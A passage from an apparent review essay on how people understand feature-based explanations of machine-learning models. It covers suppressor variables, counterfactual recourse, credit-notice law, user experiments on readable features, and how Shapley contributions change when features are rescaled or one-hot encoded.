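*C* is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, which averages 60. *Y* is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for everyone else, and *U* is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 139, the probability of diabetes is about 91% after an average breakfast but about 0.3% after a very large one, with *C* at 110, because the food accounts for most of the reading. The Shapley values therefore show carbohydrate lowering the risk of diabetes, which a patient might misread as a reason to eat more of it.

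The carbohydrate feature is easy to understand, and most people would expect it to be related to diabetes. To interpret its contribution correctly, they must also know that food and diabetes both raise blood glucose.

### Is a suppressor important?

Haufe and colleagues (2024) argue that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome, which they call the statistical association property. Shapley values, LIME and counterfactual explanations all lack this property. So do the weights of ordinary linear models, so choosing a simpler model doesn't solve the problem. A common test of faithfulness is to remove a feature and check whether the model gets worse. This test doesn't detect the problem either, because the model also gets worse without a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions despite having no statistical association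 with the outcome.

Some researchers would see that as evidence that the suppressor is important. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) quotes a definition by Covert, Lundberg and Lee, in which the important features are "those whose absence degrades" the model's performance. In the two-sensor example, the model predicts *s* perfectly with *x*<sub>2</sub>. Without it, the best possible prediction is half of *x*<sub>1</sub>, which accounts for only half of the variation in *s*. It seems odd to call *x*<sub>2</sub> unimportant. The attribution describes the model correctly, but it is a mistake to treat it as a description of the brain.

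Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, describe the disagreement in terms of different questions. A doctor with several biomarkers may ask which of them are associated with a disease. The doctor may also ask whether one of them adds information when all the others are known, because if it doesn't, there is no need to measure it. *x*<sub>2</sub> is associated with the signal only when *x*<sub>1</sub> is also known. Ewald and colleagues argue that no single score can be used to answer both questions.

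Requiring each feature to be associated with the outcome can also exclude features that are informative only in combination. If the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, neither coin alone carries information about the outcome, but together they determine it. A method that credits only features individually associated with the outcome would give both coins zero. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough.

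It is harder to say how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, replied to the 2013 paper with an experiment. They randomly divided a recording from electrodes in the brain of one resting epilepsy patient into two made-up conditions. They then added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels in one condition, so they knew which channels should matter. Two kinds of linear model gave misleading weights only when the signal was weak, and irrelevant channels seldom reached the top ten. Testing the channels one at a time also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

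This is only somewhat reassuring, because Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the correlations between channels, and shared noise makes a suppressor useful. They also concede that it is hard to tell which of their simulated situations a real dataset resembles.

Readers can also wrongly conclude that a feature with zero weight is uninformative. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that an informative feature can get a weight of zero if other features already supply its information, particularly when training penalises large weights. The LASSO regression in the child-welfare study penalises large weights, so a factor with no weight may still be related to a child's risk.

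For linear models, Haufe and colleagues (2013) suggest looking at how each feature varies with the model's output instead of looking at its weight:

$$a_i=\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(x_i,f(x)\bigr)$$

In the two-sensor example, *a*<sub>1</sub> equals the variance of the signal and *a*<sub>2</sub> is zero. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the idea in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a simple model near one input, as LIME does, and measures how each feature varies with that model's output among nearby training cases. They tested it on artificial images in which they knew the relevant pixels, and it assigned less importance to irrelevant pixels than the other methods did. To use it, an analyst needs the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

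Martin and Haufe instead change the Shapley calculation. When their method assesses one feature, it treats the others as if someone had set their values, rather than as observations that carry information about their causes. In the breakfast example, carbohydrate then gets a score of zero. But the analyst has to supply a diagram of what causes what, which in general can't be worked out from the data alone.

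Each of these methods suits some purpose, but people do not always choose with one in mind. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which practitioners mostly picked explanation methods by superficial criteria, such as the year of publication or whether the results matched their intuition.

The ambiguity matters most when the feature is sensitive. Suppose an attribution gives a large weight to sex in a hiring model. Haufe and colleagues (2024) point out that the model may be using sex to predict job performance or to remove differences between men and women from another feature, such as a test score. An auditor would probably judge these cases differently, but they can look the same in a bar chart. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about watermarks in photographs. A classifier may use a watermark as a shortcut to the answer or merely cancel out its effect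 on the image, and attribution alone can't show which.

### From a feature to an action

A rejected loan applicant often wants to know what to do next. Researchers call this kind of advice "algorithmic recourse", and counterfactual explanations seem well suited to giving it. In the example by Wachter and colleagues, the applicant at least learns what income to aim for.

But an applicant can change a model's prediction without changing the outcome it is supposed to predict. In the two-sensor example, unplugging the second sensor raises the prediction from 3 to 8 but doesn't change the brain signal. Haufe and colleagues (2024) warn that counterfactual explanations will often include such suppressors. An applicant who follows the advice in one may get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. Some applicants may only want the loan, but defaulting on it would harm them.

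Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, add that a change in a feature is not the same as an action. An applicant told "Raise your income by £15,000" still has to work out how. If they change jobs for better pay, their length of employment goes back to zero, which may count against them in the same model. Software that searches for the smallest change also needs a way to compare £5,000 more income with two more years at the same address. It can scale both by how much they vary in the training data, but this is a poor measure of how hard either would be for a particular person. The lender may also be using a different model by the time the applicant has made the change.

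A feature such as age can therefore be easy to understand but useless as advice, because people can't lower their age. Zytek and colleagues left actionability out of their list of properties, but they cite interviews by Hong and colleagues suggesting that features people can act on may be more useful when a model supports decisions.

Working out which action would help requires knowing how the features affect one another and the outcome. Haufe and colleagues (2024) cite a result by Karimi and colleagues that recourse in general requires complete knowledge of these causal relations, which lenders rarely have. Karimi and colleagues later developed methods for cases of partial knowledge.

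### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the main reasons. A lender can't state only that the applicant failed to reach the required score. A notice that gave "x12" as the reason would presumably not be specific enough either.

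The official commentary on Regulation B sets a fairly low standard beyond that. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and they must include all the main ones. For example, if "age of automobile" was a main factor, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. In the 2022 taxonomy's terms, the reasons must be understandable but need not be meaningful. A suppressor that lowered the score would apparently have to go on the notice too, with no indication of its role.

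Lenders also have some freedom in picking the main reasons. Under the commentary, they may compare an applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants. Like the choice of a baseline for Shapley values, this choice can change which factors rank highest.

European law on explanations has become more demanding since 2020, when Marcinkevičs and Vogt reported that the right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, was not legally binding. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the GDPR entitles people in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually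 applied to their data to reach the result.

The explanation must be concise and intelligible. According to the Court, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

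The suggestion works only if the customer can understand the data it refers to. The loan applicant in Rossberg and colleagues' example would not benefit from learning exactly how much more "character" they needed.

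## Experiments on how people understand features

The screeners in the child-welfare study said that odd features confused them, but nobody measured whether better features would have helped. Several groups have run controlled experiments on related questions, using different measures. Some asked people to rate how useful an explanation was, and some had them pick the better of two explanations, which measures preference. Others tested comprehension, usually by having people predict a model's output, or decision quality, by comparing people's own answers with the truth. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on the others, because people may like an explanation that they misunderstand, or understand a model well and still make poor decisions with its help.

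### Measuring a single feature

To compare features, researchers need a score for each one. In an early test that Zytek and colleagues found in their review, Yadav and colleagues had 35 crowdworkers calculate features from their formulas. The answers were either right or wrong, so the researchers did not have to rely on opinions. But people can follow a formula without understanding the result. The reverse also happens, as with the many borrowers who have a fair idea of what their credit score means but could not calculate it.

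Rossberg and colleagues' Feature Understandability Scale (2025) is a questionnaire on which people report how well they understand a feature. They rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The version for numerical features has eight statements, and the version for categorical features has nine. Most are about the feature itself, such as "I know what this feature measures" in the numerical version and "I understand all possible values of the categorical feature" in the other. The last three statements are the same in both versions: that the feature is important for the outcome, that it should be used to predict the outcome, and that its influence is fair.

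People rate a feature in the context of a particular prediction. In a sample question about loan approval from Rossberg and colleagues' later work, people learn that credit scores run from 18.4 to 118.65 and read about a customer who was refused with a score of 56.95. American borrowers, who are used to scores between 300 and 850, would know what a credit score is but probably not whether 56.95 is good. The numerical version has a separate statement about telling high values from low ones.

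Rossberg and colleagues drafted the statements from earlier research and revised them with six experts, five laypeople and a pilot group of 89. This left 28 statements, more than they wanted to keep. They then recruited 1,440 adults in six English-speaking countries, each of whom rated three of nine features. The features came from medicine, lending and hiring, and included debt, body mass index, "neoplasm stage" (how far a tumour has developed) and "personality score".

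The researchers shortened the questionnaire using factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Each group, or factor, probably reflects a single underlying attitude. They used the answers of 720 people to find the factors and to drop statements that were weak, redundant or tied to more than one factor. They then checked whether the same factors fitted the answers of the other 720 people. Both versions have two factors, one for knowing the feature and how it is measured, and one for its relation to the outcome. A single factor fitted the answers much worse.

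The fit was good by most of the standards Rossberg and colleagues adopted. However, one index of misfit was 0.092 for the numerical version, above the usual limit of 0.08, which they attribute to the small size of the statistical model and the five-point answers. Both versions also failed a chi-squared test, as is common in large samples. The analysis treated each person's three ratings as if they came from three people, so they repeated it 500 times with one randomly chosen rating per person, and the factors hardly changed.

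The two factors are moderately to strongly correlated (0.48 to 0.71), so people who know what a feature measures are more likely to consider it a sensible input, though many still do not. This supports the 2022 taxonomy's separation of "understandable" from "meaningful", which was based on experience in the field. However, the statements about importance and fairness may measure approval rather than understanding, since they would form a factor just as readily in either case.

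The difference matters because a feature's score is the average of all its ratings. Suppose everyone understands a numerical feature perfectly but thinks it unfair, and so rates it 5 on the five statements about the feature itself and 1 on the three about its use. Its score would be 28 divided by 8, or 3.5. That feature would have ranked last in a later study with data from a telephone company, where none of the 19 features scored below 3.52.

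The scale also measures only how well people think they understand a feature. None of the 1,440 participants had to answer a factual question about debt or cholesterol. Rossberg and colleagues acknowledge that confidence and knowledge of the field may affect the ratings, but they did not examine how much. A useful check would be to give the same people both the questionnaire and a short test, for instance on whether a given cholesterol reading is high.

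### Ratings of readable explanations

Zytek and colleagues tested whole explanations in their study of Pyreal, a software package that converts explanations into readable form. They recruited 94 people online, and each rated the usefulness of ten SHAP charts on a scale from 1 to 5. Five charts explained predictions of California house prices, and five explained predictions of whether a student would pass a Portuguese class. Each participant saw one dataset in readable form and the other in model-ready form, so that nobody could use the readable charts to decode the model-ready ones.

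Thirty of the participants had worked in real estate, and for this group Zytek and colleagues counted only the housing charts. They divided the rest by self-reported experience with data science, statistics or machine learning.

| Average usefulness, out of 5 | Readable form | Model-ready form |
|---|---|---|
| Little data experience (28 people) | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| More data experience (36 people) | 2.73 | 3.01 |
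| Estate industry (30 people) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

People with little data experience found about 40% of the readable charts very or extremely useful, compared with about 20% of the model-ready ones. People with more data experience rated the readable charts lower. Zytek and colleagues had built the software for people without such experience, so they expected the more experienced group to benefit less. This is possibly because trained readers can see at once from a standardised value how unusual a block is. The name "San Bruno" means very little to most people outside California, and the participants came from all over the world.

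The real estate result is the weakest of the three. The gap is only 0.16 points, and it comes from comparing two groups of about fifteen people, because each person saw the housing charts in only one form. Zytek and colleagues report no significance test for any of the three gaps, so the smaller ones could easily be due to chance.

The written comments are more informative than the averages. Twenty-three participants with little data experience said what made a model-ready chart less useful, and 21 of them mentioned trouble with the features or their normalised values. One asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean? No range, no context". Only nine mentioned confusion over features in the readable charts, and most of those wanted more detail about how a feature was calculated or what it meant in context.

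In the estate group, 13 of the 19 people who commented on model-ready charts did not understand the features or their values. Five of the ten who commented on readable charts were also confused, but three of them were confused because they took each block of houses for a single house. One could not see why there were 190 bedrooms. "Total bedrooms: 190" is in plain English and ordinary units, but people who price individual houses for a living are not used to thinking in blocks.

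Participants also criticised the model's reasoning in seven comments on readable charts but only one on model-ready charts. One wrote that median income had too great an effect on the price. The model was the same in both cases, and Zytek and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the readable charts helped people understand it. That seems plausible, since it is hard to object to the influence of a feature one can't identify. But the comments were few, and participants were not asked to predict the model's output or estimate a price, so the study did not test comprehension or decision quality.

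Zytek and colleagues followed this up with 20 new participants, who saw the readable and model-ready versions of each chart side by side and chose the more useful one. The 12 with little experience chose the readable chart in 110 of 120 pairs (92%). The other eight chose it in 61 of 80 (76%), although experienced participants in the main study had rated readable charts lower than model-ready ones. Eight people are too few to draw firm conclusions from this contradiction. The side-by-side format may also have contributed to it, because the readable chart makes the faults of the model-ready chart obvious and shows what its labels were supposed to mean. An estate agent at work would normally see only one chart, so the ratings are closer to real use than the choices.

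Neither part of the study can show which change helped, because the readable charts combined several: plainer labels, original units, whole categories instead of yes/no columns, and a neighbourhood instead of latitude and longitude. A developer with limited time would want to know whether rewording the labels alone is enough.

### Choosing features that people understand

Conversion works only if a column has a readable equivalent. Another option is to choose understandable features before training the model, which Rossberg and colleagues tried in a study published in October 2026. They used data on 7,043 customers of a telephone company, with 19 features for predicting who would switch to another provider, and medical data on 55,692 people, with 24 features for predicting who smokes. About 30 people rated each feature on the Feature Understandability Scale. Rossberg and colleagues then selected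 features in three steps:

1. Rank all the features by their importance to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.
2. Keep only those above the point where importance levels off. This left nine features in the telephone data and eight in the medical data.
3. From these, take the five that people rated as most understandable.

For comparison, they trained a second model on the five most important features, regardless of the ratings.

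| | Important and understandable | Important only |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone company | internet service, tech support, total charges, monthly charges, contract | tenure, online backup, online security, tech support, contract |
| Smoking | height, age, gender, haemoglobin, weight | Gtp, serum creatinine, height, gender, haemoglobin |

In the medical data, the ratings changed only two of the five chosen features. Age and weight replaced Gtp, a liver enzyme, and serum creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average understandability of the chosen features rose modestly, from 3.96 to 4.16 in the telephone data and from 3.54 to 3.79 in the medical data.

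A template turned the SHAP values of each prediction into a sentence or two. A typical explanation was that a customer would probably leave because, among other things, the contract was month-to-month and the monthly charges were above average, although below-average total charges made this less likely. In *Improving Explanations*, an earlier study using the same two datasets, the same group (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) had judged such sentences more understandable "at face value" and left evaluation by users for later.

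In the later study, 59 people rated explanations on a ten-statement questionnaire with total scores from 10 to 50. The explanations with more understandable features scored 1.03 points higher for the telephone data and 0.08 points higher for the medical data. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Another 60 people saw explanations from both models side by side and chose the one they understood better. They picked the explanation with more understandable features in 185 of 300 choices for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the medical data. After allowing for differences between participants and examples, Rossberg and colleagues estimate that a typical participant would choose that explanation 64.5% of the time for the telephone data and 71.6% for the medical data. The lower ends of the 95% intervals, 55.3% and 59.3%, are above the 50% expected by chance.

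Rossberg and colleagues suggest that the rating study had too few participants and that its questionnaire, which nobody has formally validated, may be too imprecise. This could be right for the telephone data, but it is less convincing for the medical data, where the 95% interval rules out an advantage of more than about one point on a scale that spans 40 points. A better explanation may be that a choice between two sentences shows which one is clearer but not by how much. If a large majority of people find one sentence only slightly clearer, they will choose it but rate both sentences nearly the same. The medical data had a stronger preference than the telephone data but a smaller difference in ratings.

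The participants also reported which explanation they understood better, but did not have to demonstrate their understanding. Most readers will find age and weight easier to follow than creatinine, but it is less clear that they learn more about why the model classifies someone as a smoker. Height appears in both explanations, and few readers would see how it relates to smoking. It probably helps the model distinguish men from women, who may smoke at different rates.

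### What understandable features cost in accuracy

Rossberg and colleagues conclude that choosing understandable features costs very little accuracy. They report balanced accuracy, which for the medical data is the average of two shares: the smokers whom the model correctly identifies and the non-smokers whom it correctly identifies. Guessing would give 50%. The two models with five features were almost equally accurate, but the models that used every feature make a more demanding comparison:

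| Balanced accuracy | All features | Five most important | Five important and understandable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company | 73.3% | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| Smoking | 83.1% | 75.4% | 75.5% |

For the medical data, replacing two blood tests with age and weight did not reduce performance, but going from 24 features to five reduced it by between seven and eight percentage points. It follows from the published figures that the full model misclassifies about 21% of non-smokers as smokers, and the model with five understandable features about 44%. The smaller model correctly identifies more of the smokers, 95% compared with 87%.

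This comparison is not exact. The figures for all features are averages over 50 random divisions of the data, using a random forest with mostly default settings. Rossberg and colleagues tuned the settings of the five-feature models, which were then tested on a single division. The choice of division can't explain the gap, because the full model's accuracy varied by only about 0.3 points between divisions. Tuning normally improves a model, so it may hide part of the accuracy lost by using fewer features. It may also be why the smaller models were slightly more accurate on the telephone data.

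Rossberg and colleagues stopped at five features to keep the explanations short and easy to take in. If brevity is part of what makes an explanation understandable, then the loss in the medical data is a result of making the explanations understandable. A developer could instead train the model on all 24 features and mention only the understandable ones in the explanation, but Rossberg and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the explanation would then leave out features the model relies on. With the medical data, a developer apparently has to accept a less accurate model, a less complete explanation, or a longer explanation with some obscure terms.

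Another reason the two small models perform almost equally well is that the selection method chooses only among features that are already important, so it was unlikely to pick a bad set. The method works best when the important features overlap. In the telephone data, total charges presumably grow with tenure, the time a customer has stayed, so a model with total and monthly charges can do without tenure. If every strong predictor in a dataset were obscure, the method would have no clearer ones to choose. The child-welfare team's report of an "almost negligible" loss after removing uninterpretable features is consistent with this. But the report gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

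### Familiar features and poor decisions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used familiar features. Some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had a model with eight, which added features such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. In each group, some could see the model's weights, and the others saw only the inputs and the prediction.

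All participants saw the same apartments, all eight facts about each, and the same predictions except for one unusual apartment. Any difference in their behavior therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The participants first guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, which tested their comprehension. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately, and those who saw all eight weights did worst, even though every feature was familiar. The number of features shown matters for this kind of comprehension, at least when people also have to deal with the weights.

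The participants then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. For ordinary apartments, people with any of the models estimated prices more accurately than a group without one, but less accurately than the model alone, so they would have done better by following it more closely. People who saw the simple model with its weights followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without weights. In the first experiment, they said they were more confident in its predictions, but this had no visible effect on their estimates, and the difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

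The first experiment included two unusual apartments to test whether people would notice a mistake by the model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not, even though they should have been better able to spot the mistake. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights made estimates further from its actual price than people who did not, and the group without a model came closest. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results.

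Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the strange layout. Their last two experiments support this. In one, people estimated the prices before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw the weights in earlier experiments. In the other, some participants read a note that pointed out the unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The note helped more than seeing the weights did, even though the model was simple and its features were familiar.

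The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show that people can understand all of a model's features, and even predict its output fairly well, without making better decisions. They do not show that obscure features are harmless, because none were used. Software that calls attention to unusual cases may help an estate agent more than further improving the feature labels.

### Placebo explanations

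In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 participants to choose which of two models they expected to perform better in the real world. Both models predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York, but one was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate. Participants saw a bar chart of feature importances for each model. The number of features in the charts varied from 1 to 19.

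Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected people's choices. They contrast this with the result of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who also worked with crowdworkers and housing prices and found that people predicted a model's output more accurately when it had fewer features. The two results are compatible because predicting a model's output and judging its quality are different tasks. The result from Dinu and colleagues also does not rule out an effect, since their estimate was 0.02 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the effect of one additional feature, a value at the upper end would mean a considerable difference between a chart with one feature and a chart with 19.

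The control group in Dinu and colleagues' experiment may be more important than the result, because without it a researcher might have credited any explanation that scored 60% with helping people. This group saw charts with randomly generated importances, which Dinu and colleagues call a "placebo explanation". They should have been right half the time, but they were right in 54.8% of their choices overall, and in 60.2% with a version of the data that included extra categorical features. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have picked the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, which was the right answer in six of the ten examples. Participants who saw SHAP charts were right 69.5% of the time on this version. On the simpler version, they were right only 52.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for those who saw random charts.

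Neither the Pyreal study nor the feature-selection study had a control that paired readable features with random contributions, though one would have been easy to add. "Median income: $34,231" is equally readable beside a false contribution and a correct one, and participants had no way to tell them apart. Their ratings and choices may reflect how pleasant an explanation is to read as much as what they learned from it.

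People's opinions about features may also be a poor guide to what helps them. Zytek and colleagues describe two studies by Zhang and colleagues, who divided photographs into patches of similar adjoining pixels. They asked people which patches mattered most for identifying the object, then had people classify images from only a few patches, chosen either by people or by applying SHAP to a model. The patches people chose were not necessarily more helpful than those chosen using SHAP. This result may not carry over to tabular data, since a patch of a photograph is very different from a column in a table. But it is a reason to be careful with the statement "I think that the feature is important for the outcome" on the Feature Understandability Scale, since people may consider a feature important and gain little from seeing it.

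### Explanations that are partly wrong

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong an explanation can be before it stops helping. They showed 200 people jagged lines that a simulated AI had put in class A or class B, a task in which common sense was of no use. Each line consisted of random ups and downs, plus an extra peak for class A or an extra valley for class B somewhere along its length. A coloured band marked the part of the line that had supposedly determined the class. Because the researchers used no trained model, they knew the classification rule exactly and could control how far off the band was.

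The band covered all of the right stretch for one group and 85%, 70% or 55% of it for the others. Each person practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Afterwards the participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who named the rule |
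|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, comprehension was clearly worse when explanations were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct. It fell no further at 55%, where people were already close to guessing, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. An explanation therefore has to be reasonably correct as well as readable, and methods that simplify it or rewrite it in other terms risk making it less correct. The experiment used only highlighted stretches of a line, so the limit for tables of data is unknown.

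A perfectly correct explanation was often not enough either. Only 23 of the 51 people who received one got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many of the rest scored close to chance. The inputs in this task are single points in time, which mean nothing by themselves. The band showed where to look without describing what to look for, and 23 people across the four groups described only the band, not the line beneath it. A label such as "peak here" would probably have helped many of them because it names something a person can recognise, but Baer and colleagues did not try this.

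The results also suggest that predicting an AI's decisions and explaining them are separate abilities. Of the 23 people who predicted well with correct explanations, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two said they had found no pattern. Some of these last 11 may have known what to look for but been unable to put it into words, while others may have learned to use the coloured band without working out what the AI was doing. A loan officer in that second position could anticipate a model's decisions but would give applicants the wrong reasons for them.

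Participants' own reports of understanding did little to distinguish these cases. With correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although predictions at those levels were barely better than chance. When the explanations were fully correct, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict somewhat better (correlations between 0.28 and 0.43). At lower levels of correctness, most correlations were close to zero.

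People may misjudge their own understanding, which is a concern for every study that relies on ratings, including those that use the Feature Understandability Scale. The scale may be less affected than most, because people can probably judge whether they know what "debt" means more reliably than whether they have understood an unfamiliar AI. Nobody has yet compared the scale's scores with a test of what people know about the features.

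## Changing the form of tabular features

To turn a model-ready chart into a readable one, software has to convert the values, such as changing a median income of 1.23 to $34,231, and then decide what contribution to show beside each converted feature. Converting the values mostly takes good record-keeping. Determining the contributions is harder because, although some carry over unchanged, others depend on how the developer groups the columns or can't be recovered at all.

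### Four forms of the same data

Zytek and colleagues built their software, Pyreal, around four forms that a table of data can take, which they call feature spaces. They illustrate them with the location of a block of houses in San Francisco:

| Form | Purpose | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the form in which the data arrived | latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5 |
| Model-ready | what the model needs to make a prediction | neighborhood_is_oceanview = True |
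| Algorithm-ready | what the explanation method expects | neighborhood = Oceanview |
| Readable | what users find most natural | neighborhood = Oceanview (San Francisco) |

For most explanation methods, the algorithm-ready form is the same as the model-ready form. The two differ when a method shuffles or replaces values one column at a time. Shuffling or replacing one-hot columns separately can put a block in two neighbourhoods at once, or in none, so the model predicts a price for a block that can't exist. Shuffling a single neighbourhood column avoids this problem.

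Pyreal converts the original data into algorithm-ready form and runs the explanation method on it. Whenever the method needs a prediction, Pyreal converts the relevant row into model-ready form. Once the explanation is finished, Pyreal returns it to the original form by undoing the steps that made features harder to read, then converts it to the readable form by applying steps that make them easier to read. Finally, it converts the block's own values so the chart can show them beside the contributions. Developers only have to mark each step as needed by the model, the explanation method or the reader.

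These changes are not very complicated, but they require code. Zytek and colleagues complained in 2022 that many machine-learning libraries prepare data for a model but offer no way to undo this for an explanation.

### A rule for each conversion

How Pyreal undoes a step depends on the step and on the kind of explanation:

| Change made for the model | Rule for SHAP contributions | Rule for similar cases and counterfactuals |
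|---|---|---|
| Scaling | leave them unchanged | restore the original values from saved constants |
| One-hot encoding | add up the contributions of the columns | turn the columns back into one category |
| Binning | use the contribution of the bin that contains the value | keep the bin and state its limits |
| Merging categories | use the contribution of the merged category | keep the merged category and list its members |
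| Leaving out a feature | set its contribution to zero | show its value as "any" |

Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that transforming a feature smoothly and reversibly, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the feature's Shapley value unchanged. This covers standardisation, changes of unit and logarithms, so log(humidity) gets exactly the same contribution as humidity. The proof compares two versions of one model, but training a new model on rescaled data usually produces a different model, whose contributions may differ.

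A model's weights depend on the units of its features, because each weight describes the effect of a one-unit change. Salih (2024), in *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine*, points out that a doctor may want to tell a patient how much one more kilogram of body weight raises the risk of heart disease, and that a model trained on standardised weights doesn't give this figure directly. For a linear model, dividing the model's weight by the feature's standard deviation gives the figure. If a risk score rises by 0.3 for each standard deviation of body weight, and the standard deviation is 15 kilograms, the score rises by 0.02 per kilogram. For a non-linear model, there is no single figure in any units, since the effect of one more kilogram may depend on the patient's current weight and other features.

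The rule for binning is convenient but can mislead readers. Suppose a model receives age only as a ten-year range, and Pyreal prints "age: 39" beside the contribution for the range 30 to 39. A 38-year-old would get the same contribution and a 40-year-old might get a very different one, but a reader would naturally assume that both would differ slightly from the 39-year-old's. Printing the range next to the age would prevent this misunderstanding.

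Some steps have no rule. If a developer divides the number of rooms by the number of households and gives the model only the result, the contribution of "rooms per household" doesn't determine how much of it belongs to rooms and how much to households. When Pyreal reaches such a step, it either skips it or stops converting, depending on whether later steps can work without it, so a reader may get a chart that is only partly in readable form. The missing rule matters less for people like the heart-surgery clinicians, who wanted to see the readings behind an average, because software can link an average to its readings without dividing up its contribution.

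### One feature or several columns

One-hot columns are tedious to read separately. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts lung cancer and receives smoking status as two columns, "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". An explanation may list being a non-smoker and not being a smoker as two separate reasons for a patient's low risk. Hwang and colleagues, like Pyreal, add up the contributions of a categorical feature's columns to measure its total effect.

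Adding them up seems harmless, because the total still equals the prediction minus the baseline. But it generally gives a different answer from treating the category as one feature. In the toy model of house prices, location contributed +$45,000 and income −$65,000. Suppose the developer now encodes location as two columns, "inland" and "near the bay". Each column gives away the other, so this adds no information and changes no prediction. But there are now three features to put in order instead of two, and the Shapley values, again using replacements that fit the known features, come out as follows:

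| | Location as one feature | Location as two columns |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −$65,000 | −$70,000 |
| Location | +$45,000 | +$25,000 for each column, +$50,000 in total |
| Sum | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |

The contribution of income changes even though the developer did not change the income column. Income still lowers the expected price by $50,000 when it comes first and by $80,000 when location is already known, but it now comes first in a third of the orders instead of half, so its average contribution moves from −$65,000 to −$70,000.

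The difference can be larger when features matter only in combination. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three columns all have the right values and 0 otherwise, and an unknown column counts as wrong. A column then changes the output only if it is the last to become known, which happens in a third of the orders, so each column gets 1/3. If the developer merges two of the columns into one feature, each of the two remaining features comes last in half the orders and gets 1/2. The merged feature gets less than the 2/3 its columns had in total, while the unmerged column rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

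Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the two approaches agree if the model is a sum of separate parts, one for each group of columns, and the groups are statistically independent. The toy model fails the first condition, because a high income adds more to the price near the bay than inland. Real data rarely meet the second, since richer people tend to live in particular places.

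Researchers disagree about whether it is a mistake to add up the Shapley values of a category's columns. Amoukou and colleagues call the practice "generally not justified and false", and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a common misconception. The latter recommends the Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value that respects the grouping of the columns. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) instead treats the sum as a natural way to score a group, because the scores still add up to the right total. The sum is correct for a model with three separate features. It is wrong only as a measure of what location contributed as a single feature, but that is how a reader would interpret "near the bay: +$50,000". Treating the category as one feature also makes the result independent of how the developer encoded it.

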